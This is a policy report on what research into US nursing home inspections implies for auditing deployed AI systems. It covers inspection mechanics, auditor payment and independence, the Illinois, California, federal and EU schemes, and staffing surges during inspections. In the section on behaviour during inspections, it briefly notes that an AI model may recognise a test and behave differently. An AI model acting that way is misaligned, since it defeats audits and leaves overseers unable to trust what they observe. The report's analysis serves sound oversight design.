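# What nursing home inspection research reveals about auditing deployed AI systems

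## How nursing homes are inspected and when the comparison with AI holds

Nursing homes in the United States house older and disabled people who need daily help or nursing care. About 1.2 million people live in some 14,700 homes, according to *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Nearly all homes take money from Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and from Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. To keep receiving this money, a home must meet federal standards, and inspectors visit to check that it does. Officials call the visit a "survey" and the inspector a "surveyor".

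The inspection system dates from 1987 and is unusually well documented. In most industries, nobody can observe how a firm behaves between inspections. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) point out in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that nursing homes are an exception, because they report daily staffing from payroll and Medicare's data show when residents die. Researchers can therefore study how inspections affect nursing homes, as well as what inspectors write down.

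That record is useful to anyone designing AI audits, because they face choices that nursing home regulators made decades ago: who inspects, how often, with how much warning, and with what consequences. An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated criteria by someone outside the responsible team. Laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 would make such audits far more common.

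### The 1987 law and the agencies that apply it

The federal government began overseeing nursing homes in 1965, when Congress created Medicare and Medicaid. Two decades later the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, reported that many certified homes gave inadequate and "sometimes shockingly deficient" care, and that oversight was uneven and ineffective. Congress responded with the Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987. As the National Academies' *The National Imperative to Improve Nursing Home Quality* (2022) recounts, the act set tougher national standards and required homes to collect standard data on their residents. It also added penalties milder than expulsion from the programmes and required unannounced inspections every 9 to 15 months. Regulators have revised the standards since, most heavily in 2016, but the general structure remains.

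State agencies carry out most nursing home inspections on behalf of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge. The inspector general of the federal health department describes agreements between CMS and the states as the basis for the states' inspection duties (HHS OIG, 2022). CMS can review and overrule a state's findings. It also conducts some comparative inspections, in which a federal team independently inspects a home within 60 days of the state's visit.

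States license nursing homes too, but they have historically excluded few of them because regulators regard revoking a licence as a drastic step. The National Academies conclude that the federal conditions for payment are stricter than state licensing.

### One inspection from start to finish

Federal regulations, reproduced in the eCFR's *Survey and Certification of Long-Term Care Facilities*, require a state agency to inspect each home no later than 15 months after its last routine inspection and to keep the statewide average gap at 12 months or less. Anyone who tips off a home about the date faces a fine of up to $2,000, a figure the government adjusts each year. To make the date hard to guess, CMS also instructs states in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026) to vary the day of the week and the time of the month, and to avoid the month of the previous inspection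 if possible. At least 10% of inspections must start on a weekend, before 6 a.m. or after 5 p.m., and half of those must start on a Saturday or Sunday. CMS reasons that inspectors who arrive without warning are more likely to see the care that residents usually get.

The timing of inspections is still fairly regular. Gandhi and colleagues found that 74% took place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. A later section covers what homes do with that knowledge.

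States also miss the deadline. KFF found that 87% of homes had received a routine inspection in the 15 months to May 2026, while 3% had not had one since before January 2024. The backlog is concentrated in a few states. Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein maintain *Nursing Home Inspect* (2017), a database for the news organisation ProPublica. In August 2026 it showed that 86% of homes in Alabama and 56% in Virginia had gone two years or more without a routine inspection.

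An inspection team usually has up to five inspectors, including at least one registered nurse, and spends 4.9 days on site on average, according to Gandhi and colleagues. Inspectors must pass a federal test before they can work unsupervised. They may not inspect a home if they have worked there in the past two years, have a financial interest in it, or have a close relative living there. After entering the home, the team normally has to stay for at least five hours and continue the next day. Otherwise, inspectors could introduce themselves and leave, giving the home a night to prepare.

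After a short opening meeting with whoever is in charge, the inspectors spread out. They cannot examine every resident, so they work from a sample. North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS, trains its inspectors to sample about 20% of residents, up to 35 in larger homes. They pick 70% of the sample before they arrive and the rest on site, where they can add vulnerable residents such as people with Alzheimer's disease. They look at the kitchen early and watch the first full meal served after they arrive.

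Inspectors watch staff give care and medicines, interview residents and employees, and read residents' assessments and written care plans. They also judge whether the assessments are accurate. They can check each source against the others, because a care plan may prescribe the right diet while the resident is eating something else.

Before leaving, the team holds an exit conference and describes its preliminary findings. CMS tells inspectors to invite a few residents and the ombudsman, an official who represents residents' interests. Inspectors may not reveal how serious a grade they intend to give, except in the gravest cases. They also may not offer general praise or advise the home on how to comply.

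A supervisor at the state agency then reviews the findings, and the home receives a statement of deficiencies. A deficiency is a recorded failure to meet a federal standard, and inspectors can cite more than 200 kinds. Gandhi and colleagues report that inspections between 2013 and 2019 resulted in an average of 5.5 deficiencies, and that about 84% of inspections resulted in at least one.

The home has 10 calendar days to submit a plan of correction, which lists what it will do about each deficiency and by when. It can also dispute the findings within those 10 days. The state agency then checks that the home has done what it promised, usually by revisiting. It can make up to three revisits, and in 99.4% of inspection cycles the last revisit takes place within 20 weeks of the original visit. A home that has still not corrected its deficiencies after six months risks losing its federal contract.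 Regulators can impose fines and other penalties before then.

Finally, the results become public. Anyone may request the statement of deficiencies, and officials must release it within 14 days of giving it to the home. CMS posts the latest results on Care Compare, its website for people choosing a home. The results also count the most in the public Five-Star rating, which includes staffing and quality measures as well. ProPublica's database lets readers search the text of more than 90,000 reports.

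State agencies also investigate complaints, usually from residents or their families, and these visits follow no fixed schedule. According to KFF, one in four deficiencies in the latest cycle came from these investigations.

The other variation is a shorter inspection, which CMS (2026) announced in July 2026 for homes with a five-star rating and a clean recent record, about 12% of all homes. PALTmed (2026), an association for long-term care clinicians, says it covers every required area in roughly half the time, with fewer inspectors and a smaller sample of residents. CMS set 8 September as the starting date and revised its instructions, *Nursing Home Risk-Based Survey National Implementation* (2026), on 29 September.

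### How inspectors grade a deficiency

Every deficiency gets a letter from A to L based on its severity (how much harm it did or could do) and its scope (how much of the home it affected).

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4: immediate jeopardy to health or safety | J | K | L |
| Level 3: actual harm | G | H | I |
| Level 2: no actual harm, but potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
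| Level 1: potential for minimal harm only | A | B | C |

A home whose worst grade is A, B or C is still in "substantial compliance", and grade A does not appear on the official statement. D is the lowest grade that puts a home out of compliance.

KFF read a sample of inspection reports and published examples. One home got a D because staff were slow to answer call bells from residents who depended on them. Another got a G because staff left a bed rail down and a resident fell out of bed and broke a thigh bone. A third got a J because staff failed to make sure a resident with cognitive impairment received thickened liquid, which stops food and drink from going into the lungs.

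Inspectors can assign a J, which is an immediate jeopardy rating, when a failure has caused or is likely to cause serious harm or death. They can therefore rate a danger that has not yet hurt anyone as more severe than a failure that broke a resident's leg.

The letter grades also leave out detail. Suppose a failure harmed one resident and exposed the whole home to a lesser risk. CMS instructs inspectors to grade by the highest severity, so the failure normally gets a G, for isolated actual harm. A reader who sees only the letter would not know that the whole home was at risk. CMS does tell inspectors to examine more residents in such a case to rule out something worse.

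Most deficiencies are rated near the low end of the grid. KFF analysed about 137,000 of them from the latest inspection cycle, nearly all dating from January 2024 to May 2026. About 93% were at level 2, and 69% of those were isolated, so close to two thirds of all deficiencies were rated D. About 5%, or 6,700, involved actual harm (level 3) or immediate jeopardy (level 4). Because homes usually have several deficiencies each, a larger share of homes, about 28%, had at least one at level 3 or 4. These figures reflect what inspectors recorded, which may differ from what happened to residents.

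### Developers and deployers

At least two kinds of organisation can be held responsible for an AI system. A developer builds the model or system, and a deployer uses it in its own work or services. For example, an employer might screen job applications with AI, or a taxi operator might run driverless cars. Some companies are both developers and deployers.

A nursing home resembles an AI deployer. Inspectors judge how the home uses its equipment, but they do not visit the factories that make it. In one of KFF's examples, a deficiency graded E, a home had not properly trained its staff to operate a Hoyer lift, a hoist for moving people who cannot move themselves. The hoist itself may have worked perfectly. Many failures of deployed AI could likewise come from how the system is used, and an auditor who tested only the model would miss them.

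If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a doctor should see first, an auditor would start with the model as the hospital has configured it: the version in use, the instructions the hospital has added, the patient data the model can access, and the score at which it raises an alarm. Two hospitals can buy the same model and have systems that behave quite differently, so a certificate from the developer covers only part of what the auditor needs to check.

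The auditor would also ask about the people working with the system, including who reads the alarms, how many arrive in an hour, what training the readers have had, and how often they overrule the model. A rule that a doctor must confirm every decision does little to catch errors if the doctor has four seconds for each one.

The records would include logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with overrides, complaints, incidents and software updates. Nursing home inspectors compare a resident's paperwork with the resident. AI auditors would do the equivalent by sampling logged cases and finding out what happened to those patients.

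Interviews with residents are the hardest part of a nursing home inspection to copy in an AI audit. Inspectors can talk to residents because they are in the building. People affected by an AI system may be scattered, and some will not know that a model was used in their case, as may happen with a rejected job applicant. An auditor would have to find these people through the deployer's records, which gives the deployer some control over whom the auditor meets.

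Audits of developers examine other things, such as how a company trains a model, tests it before release and protects it from theft. Nursing home evidence is a weaker guide to these audits, although developers also respond to incentives.

### A test for carrying findings over

Whether a nursing home finding applies to AI depends on what produced it.

Some findings come from incentives. A home pays for nursing hours every day but faces a routine inspection only about once a year, so its managers have a reason to spend more on nursing when a visit seems close. A deployer that pays people to review an AI system's decisions and expects an audit every spring has the same reason to hire reviewers in winter and let them go in summer. Such findings should apply to that deployer, but not to one whose safeguards run automatically at no extra cost or one that loses nothing from a bad audit.

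Other findings depend on human judgement. Inspectors grade the scope of a failure by deciding whether it affected "a very limited number" of residents or more, and CMS gives no figure for this. They must also decide whether serious harm was likely before they can find immediate jeopardy. An auditor makes the same kind of judgement when deciding whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice was an isolated error or a systemic fault, and auditors can disagree just as inspectors can. Evidence on how much inspectors disagree is therefore relevant to that kind of audit, but much less relevant when a program counts errors against a fixed threshold.

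Findings about nursing homes themselves, rather than how they are inspected, need separate evidence before they can be applied to AI. For example, if homes with more nurses have fewer deaths, that reflects the care frail people need. It doesn't show how many people should supervise an AI system, or whether adding more would help. Only studies of AI systems in use can settle those questions.

Results from a single study can differ in how well they apply to AI auditing. Gandhi and colleagues show that nursing homes' effort varies with the likelihood of an inspection, and that residents' survival varies with effort. The first result is about incentives and is a reasonable guide to how AI deployers behave, while the second is about the care of sick people. Gandhi and colleagues also chart inspection timing in eight other American regimes, including New York restaurants, mines, public housing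 and drug manufacturing. In all eight, the time since the last visit helps to predict the next one. This is decent evidence that inspection agencies in general fall into a rhythm, and AI auditors may well do so too. It does not show how restaurants or mines respond, because effort was measured only in nursing homes.

A sceptic could reasonably object that researchers have barely tested whether these findings apply from one country's care homes to another's, let alone to software. In *Regulation of long-term care for older persons*, Pot, Kok and colleagues searched five databases up to December 2022 for empirical research on how regulators oversee care for older people. They found 31 studies, all from high-income countries and only six from the United States alone, and did not assess the studies' quality. The wider literature is larger, because they excluded work that used inspection scores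 merely to predict something else. Still, this is little evidence on which to base general laws about inspection.

The test yields expectations, some of which can be checked in advance. One can find out what a deployer's safeguards cost, whether it can scale them up and down, and what it could lose from a bad audit. If the answers resemble a nursing home's, the nursing home result is a sensible starting assumption until AI audits produce their own data.

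Four differences between the two settings recur in this report. A deployer or its supplier can change software overnight, so an audit result may be out of date within days of publication. One model can serve thousands of sites, so the same fault can appear in all of them at once, whereas a badly run home harms only its own residents. Auditors can run thousands of tests on an AI system cheaply, but a nursing home inspector can observe some care, such as serving lunch, only when it happens. No full list of AI deployers exists, while CMS has the address of every home it pays.

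## Who would audit AI systems and who would pay the auditors

State employees inspect nursing homes at public expense, and the homes neither choose the inspectors nor pay for the visits. Under most American AI audit schemes of 2026, the audited company would choose, hire and pay the auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers. California followed on 9 September with two linked laws. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, private bodies that it considers qualified to assess AI systems. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026)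 in July, a month after releasing a broader discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

| | Nursing homes | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo checks | Every home that takes Medicare or Medicaid money | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Nobody; developers and deployers may volunteer | Developers of the largest models, in two tiers |
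| Who chooses the auditor | The state agency | The developer | The audited company | The developer; the top tier must use a licensed organisation |
| Who pays | The public | The developer | The audited company | The developer |
| Access | Premises, residents, staff and records | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | No general right; the auditor must report gaps | Materials, staff and systems |
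| How often | About once a year | Yearly from 2028 | No set interval | Yearly; at least every six months for the top tier |
| What the public sees | The statement of deficiencies | A summary and a redacted report | No duty to publish | A summary and a redacted report of the yearly audit |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of federal funding | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | None for the company; the auditor can lose its registration | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order; $1 million for breaking the audit rules |

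### Illinois

The Illinois audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Few companies meet both conditions. Each must hire an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including access to people who understand the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The Act does not create a licence for these auditors or provide for a second team to repeat some of their work, as CMS does with comparative inspections.

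The auditor's main task is to check whether the developer has followed its "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how the developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks. These are risks that its model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and internal use of models, but lets the developer set its own risk thresholds and safeguards. In Illinois, a developer that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it could therefore get a clean report. Nursing home inspectors, by contrast, apply federal standards that the home did not write.

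Auditors may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer can make them read on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. Such restrictions are reasonable because a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. But an auditor without notes or copies has little to show anyone who later wants to check the audit.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. A nursing home, by contrast, cannot redact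 its statement of deficiencies before regulators read it.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework are both violations, so an honest audit report could expose the company that paid for it to a fine. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Later costs may be larger. Cooley, another law firm, warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer an auditor who words findings mildly.

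*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers hold a trial audit before audits become mandatory. A trial could lead companies to fix real problems early, but it could also teach them which documents an auditor will ask for.

### California

From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law. To register, an auditor files a description of its services, any certifications it holds and its operating procedure. Unlike nursing home inspectors, applicants do not have to pass an exam.

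The law does have detailed rules on independence. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to design or run. An audit firm may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months, compared with two years for nursing home inspectors. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while working on the audit, so an auditor could accept an offer the day after finishing. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

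The auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access. Where appropriate, it must also recommend ways to fix each deficiency. CMS forbids its inspectors to give such advice. Recommendations are useful to the client, but an auditor that returns the next year may have to judge measures it proposed.

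SB 813 gives the state until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organisations. These organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as payment does not depend on the result. The law states that nobody has to hire one.

A company might still want an assessment to reassure customers or to help defend against a lawsuit. Under the enacted text, an audit that meets the state's criteria is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. Earlier versions offered companies much more legal protection. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. By removing these provisions, legislators took away a strong reason to volunteer for an audit, but also a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

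### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would sort developers into tiers by their finances over the previous three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation.

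That organisation's job would be wider than an Illinois auditor's. It would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This standard is so open that two competent organisations could easily reach different answers. The verifier could question staff and examine systems, and the developer's security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored". The verifier would send its reports to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first.

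The bill also gives verifiers a reason not to be lenient. The government would have to revoke the licence of any organisation that verified models with inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress would receive a yearly report on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model. The developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire.

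The June discussion draft had required verification twice a year. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it would also have shielded verifiers from liability. Such a shield might attract more firms to a new market, but it would weaken one of the usual penalties for careless work.

Congress had not acted on the bill by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. In its July form, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the act's targets.

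### Which schemes reach deployers

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers. If a hospital in Chicago used a frontier model to rank emergency patients, the developer would need an audit but the hospital would not. The federal bill would leave states free to regulate deployers. Cooley notes that California's and New York's earlier laws on frontier developers do not require audits.

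The two new California laws could cover deployers, because they apply to AI systems as well as models and SB 813 refers to systems "in operation". But deployers would be audited only if they volunteered or another law required it. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that many businesses already pay outside firms to audit their AI systems. Businesses that volunteer are unlikely to be typical, because a business that suspects its system is unsafe has less reason to invite an auditor.

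California legislators have tried to go further by requiring audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists several attempts. One version of a 2025 law on companion chatbots would have required their operators to undergo regular audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the law passed. They also removed an audit requirement from a bill on bias in health care AI. The governor vetoed a bill on children's chatbots, an earlier version of which had required audits. Two other bills, still before the legislature in July, would have required yearly audits of chatbot operators. The committee wrote that California had not yet enacted any audit requirement for AI systems or models.

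The committee suggests that legislators and businesses were interested in auditing but were held back because they had no agreed system for deciding who could audit, by what standards and under whose supervision. The September laws are an attempt to build that system first and leave mandates for later.

Other states are at an earlier stage. According to DLA Piper, Virginia's SB 384 instructs state officials to study whether verification organisations are feasible and what effect they would have. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes. New York City already requires employers to obtain bias audits of some hiring software.

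The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers before using such a system on them, and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score creditworthiness, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A company that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

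Under the original timetable, most of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Some smaller duties, including disclosure of deepfakes, still apply from August 2026.

The AI Act does not make deployers hire an outside auditor. National authorities can demand deployers' records and investigate, which is closer to the nursing home model, but the Act sets no inspection interval like the 15-month limit between nursing home inspections. Cooley reports that Vietnam instead requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. That schedule suits software better than yearly visits do, because software can change overnight.

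Nursing home evidence is most relevant to deployers, but the strongest American audit duties, including those in Illinois, fall on developers. Findings about staff and daily conduct will therefore have little application in Illinois, though findings about who pays the auditor apply there directly.

### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the environmental regulator. The state certified the auditors and limited how many years in a row they could work for the same plant. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants.

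The researchers left about half the plants under the old system and moved the other 233 to a new one. The trial assigned auditors to those 233 plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so they no longer depended on the plants for work. Independent technicians returned to some plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

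Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, a common air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the difference cannot be due to better auditors.

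Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. False reports had let plants avoid the cost of cleaning up, and the regulator's threats became more believable once the reports were truthful.

The Gujarat trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements, or how much central payment would achieve without a bonus for accuracy. It is still a serious warning for Illinois, because the incentive behind the result exists wherever a company chooses its auditor and benefits from a clean report. Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove that incentive, since a dissatisfied developer can hire another auditor the next year.

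An auditor of frontier AI developers might have only a few possible clients, while the auditors in Gujarat had hundreds of plants. Losing a client would therefore hurt more, which increases the pressure to please them. Some AI audits would also be harder to check. In Gujarat, technicians could check an auditor's work by taking another reading from the same chimney. Some AI tests are just as easy to repeat, and probably cheaper, but a conclusion that a developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework is much harder to verify, especially if the auditor could not take notes.

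### Private accreditation in American health care

American hospitals are a closer comparison. To qualify for Medicare, a hospital can go through a state inspection or get accredited by an approved private body. The largest of these, the Joint Commission, charges the hospitals it accredits.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared state inspections of hospitals with the Joint Commission's accreditation inspections in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). State agencies had re-inspected 500 accredited hospitals between 2000 and 2002 and found serious deficiencies in 157. The Joint Commission had not identified any in 123 of those (78%). State inspectors miss things too, and some problems may have appeared between the two visits, but timing alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

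The evidence on patient outcomes looks more favourable to accreditation. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) covers more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over in 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals under state inspection, but the difference did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Death rates after surgery were 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, but patients rated their experience slightly better at state-inspected hospitals.

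Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and those that do differ in size and location from those that don't, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the inspector. It suggests that a private reviewer can miss many deficiencies without measurably worse outcomes for patients, perhaps because some deficiencies matter little to survival or because hospitals face other pressures to be safe. Similarly, the number of findings an AI auditor misses may not show how much harm resulted.

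The federal government considered letting states accept private accreditation in place of their own nursing home inspections, but decided against it. The Reagan administration proposed the change in 1982. After an outcry, Congress commissioned the Institute of Medicine study that led to the 1987 reforms. CMS's predecessor reconsidered the idea in a 1998 report to Congress and concluded that the possible savings did not justify the risk to residents. Homes can still seek accreditation, but states inspect accredited homes too.

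### The case for private auditors

Private auditors may have more expertise than government inspectors. Few people can examine the safety of a frontier model, and AI companies pay them far more than a state agency could. A private firm can also hire quickly and spread its specialists across several clients. Many state agencies already have too few nurses to inspect nursing homes, and machine learning researchers would probably be harder to hire.

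Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that licensed verifiers keep the rules flexible because Congress would not have to pass technical standards that might soon be out of date. The California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to an earlier version of SB 813, which would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards. It argued that seven people could not know enough about hospitals, banks, transport and everything else that uses AI. Legislators later dropped the commission in favour of working groups.

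The expertise argument has a weakness, however. The Chamber and three technology trade groups also told legislators that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent", without common standards or enough resources. If so, private firms are short of qualified people too, and moving the work out of government would not fix the shortage. BSA, a software trade association, told MLex that California was moving too quickly for this reason. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless backed both the Illinois and California laws, while asking for national standards.

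Public payment removes the auditor's fear of losing the client, but it does not guarantee independence. Nursing homes pressure state inspectors, and an agency can be timid or close to the industry it regulates.

A scheme can use private auditors without letting the audited company choose them. The auditors in Gujarat's new system were still private firms. Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them, according to the California committee's analysis. Illinois already charges large frontier developers for the cost of administering its Act. Legislators could add audit fees to that charge and have the state assign the auditors.

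Developers could fairly object to opening their most sensitive systems to a firm they had not picked. Licensing and strict confidentiality rules would help. The supply of auditors is a harder problem, because random assignment does little good if only two firms are qualified and one has just advised the developer. Until more firms qualify, a state could let the developer reject one assigned auditor, or let it choose its own auditor but have another team repeat part of every audit.

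### What else makes an audit independent

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews audit systems in finance, the environment, health and other fields, and argues that requiring audits will not by itself make AI companies accountable. The results depend not only on who pays the auditors but also on who can start an audit, what the auditor may see, who supervises auditors and what must happen after a bad finding.

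Raji and colleagues distinguish auditors who have a contract with the company from outsiders without one, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups. Contracted auditors usually get better access, but the company can influence what they examine and publish. Outsiders can choose their own questions but often have to work without the company's cooperation and may face legal threats. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting AI incidents, to help direct audits where they are needed, and a board to oversee the auditors.

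All the American schemes here rely on contracted auditors. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act would let a public body approve verifiers and withdraw that approval, which is a step towards the proposed board. Illinois has nothing similar. None of the three gives journalists or patients' groups a right to examine a model.

Illinois lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most types of incident in the definition involve death, injury or a catastrophe, whereas a complaint to a nursing home regulator can concern a cold meal or an unanswered call bell. Officials must review the incident reports that developers file, but reviewing reports from the public is optional, and the Act does not provide for a public report to trigger an audit.

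## How behaviour changes while inspectors are present

Even an independent auditor may not see normal conditions. Nursing home staff know when inspectors are in the building, and managers can bring in extra nurses until the inspectors leave. Similarly, a company can show AI auditors a different set-up from the one its users get, and an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently.

### The days around an inspection

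Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured how much nursing homes change while inspectors are present. They took staffing data for 2017 to 2019 from the Payroll-Based Journal, the federal database of hours worked each day in every certified home, and daily admissions and discharges for 2014 to 2019 from residents' records. The data cover more than 15,000 homes.

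Homes differ widely in size and staffing, so Chen and Dillender compared each home with itself. They labelled the last day of an inspection day 0 and examined the 100 days on either side. Days more than 30 days from day 0 showed what was normal for that home, allowing for the year, the month and the day of the week. Their estimate of the home's response is the difference between that norm and the days near day 0. The estimate would be wrong if something else regularly happened to homes on the same dates, but inspections fall fairly evenly across the year apart from holidays, and leaving out any single week of the year made little difference to the results.

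Staffing peaked on the day before the inspection ended.

| Outcome | Change on the peak day | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse hours | +10.2 | +8.0% |
| Nurse assistant hours | +6.6 | +3.4% |
| Hours of all staff | +23.6 | +5.9% |
| Admissions | about −0.07 per home | −9% |
| Temporary discharges | about +0.01 per home | +4.3% |

The increase in nurse hours is a little more than one eight-hour shift, in a home that normally uses about 128 nurse hours a day. It is about a quarter of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Hours rose for every main type of staff, by 2% to about 40%. Registered nurses, who have more training and cost more, also did a slightly larger share of the nursing. The homes' own employees, rather than temporary workers, worked nearly all the extra nursing hours.

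A temporary discharge means that a resident leaves a nursing home and returns to one within two weeks. Nearly all the additional temporary discharges during inspections were to a hospital, and the residents came back to the same home. With fewer residents, a home has more staff per resident without hiring anyone. Some of these residents may have needed hospital care that staff would otherwise have overlooked, but sicker residents were no more likely than others to be among the extra transfers, which makes that explanation less convincing. Even on the peak day, there was only about one additional transfer per 100 homes, which matters to the resident who is moved but barely affects staffing ratios.

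Nearly all of the changes seen during an inspection disappeared the next day, when staff hours fell to slightly below normal. More residents had flu and pneumococcal vaccinations around the time of an inspection, but this increase faded more slowly, over two weeks, as new residents replaced vaccinated ones. Antipsychotic use fell slightly, although the estimate is imprecise. Physical restraint, which homes reported for only 1% of residents, hardly changed.

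Some of the extra hours may have gone into answering inspectors' questions and finding records. That could explain why administrators worked longer, but not the vaccinations. Either way, inspectors saw a better-staffed home than residents usually live in. Inspection ratings could still rank homes roughly correctly, but they are a poor guide to whether a home meets a minimum standard on an ordinary day.

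### Which homes respond most

Staff hours rose more at for-profit homes, at homes with poor previous ratings and in areas where homes compete for residents. They also rose more where registered nurses were plentiful. Temporary discharges increased most at homes affiliated with a hospital, which can presumably arrange a transfer more easily. These are correlations, and for-profit homes differ from others in many ways. But one would expect this pattern if homes respond when they have something to gain and the means to respond.

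AI deployers differ in the same respects. Suppose a lender uses a model to reject loan applications and hires an outside agency to review the rejections. The lender could easily ask the agency to double the number of reviewers for audit week. A small charity with only one trained reviewer couldn't do the same, however much it wanted a good report.

Chen and Dillender could not establish how much of the response comes before inspectors arrive, because CMS requires inspectors to report the date an inspection ends but not the date it starts, and the start dates they do report are unreliable. Nurse hours were above normal from about ten days before the end date. An average inspection lasts about half that long, so the early increase could come from unusually long inspections or from homes that knew an inspection was coming.

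Two details suggest that at least some homes prepare before inspectors arrive. Nursing homes often set rotas in advance, so extra staff on the first day may mean that managers expected the inspection. Vaccinations and temporary discharges also peaked earlier than staffing, and both help a home more if it completes them before inspectors look. Neither detail is proof, since managers can also call in off-duty nurses once inspectors arrive.

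AI audit schemes can easily avoid this gap in the data by requiring a record of when the company learned of the audit and when the auditor began and finished.

### Whether surprise helps

American nursing home inspections are already unannounced, so the responses that Chen and Dillender measured occur even without official notice. Few studies address whether surprise visits uncover more than announced ones. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found only three relevant articles. A later Australian review of hospital accreditation, Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues' *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (2017), found four.

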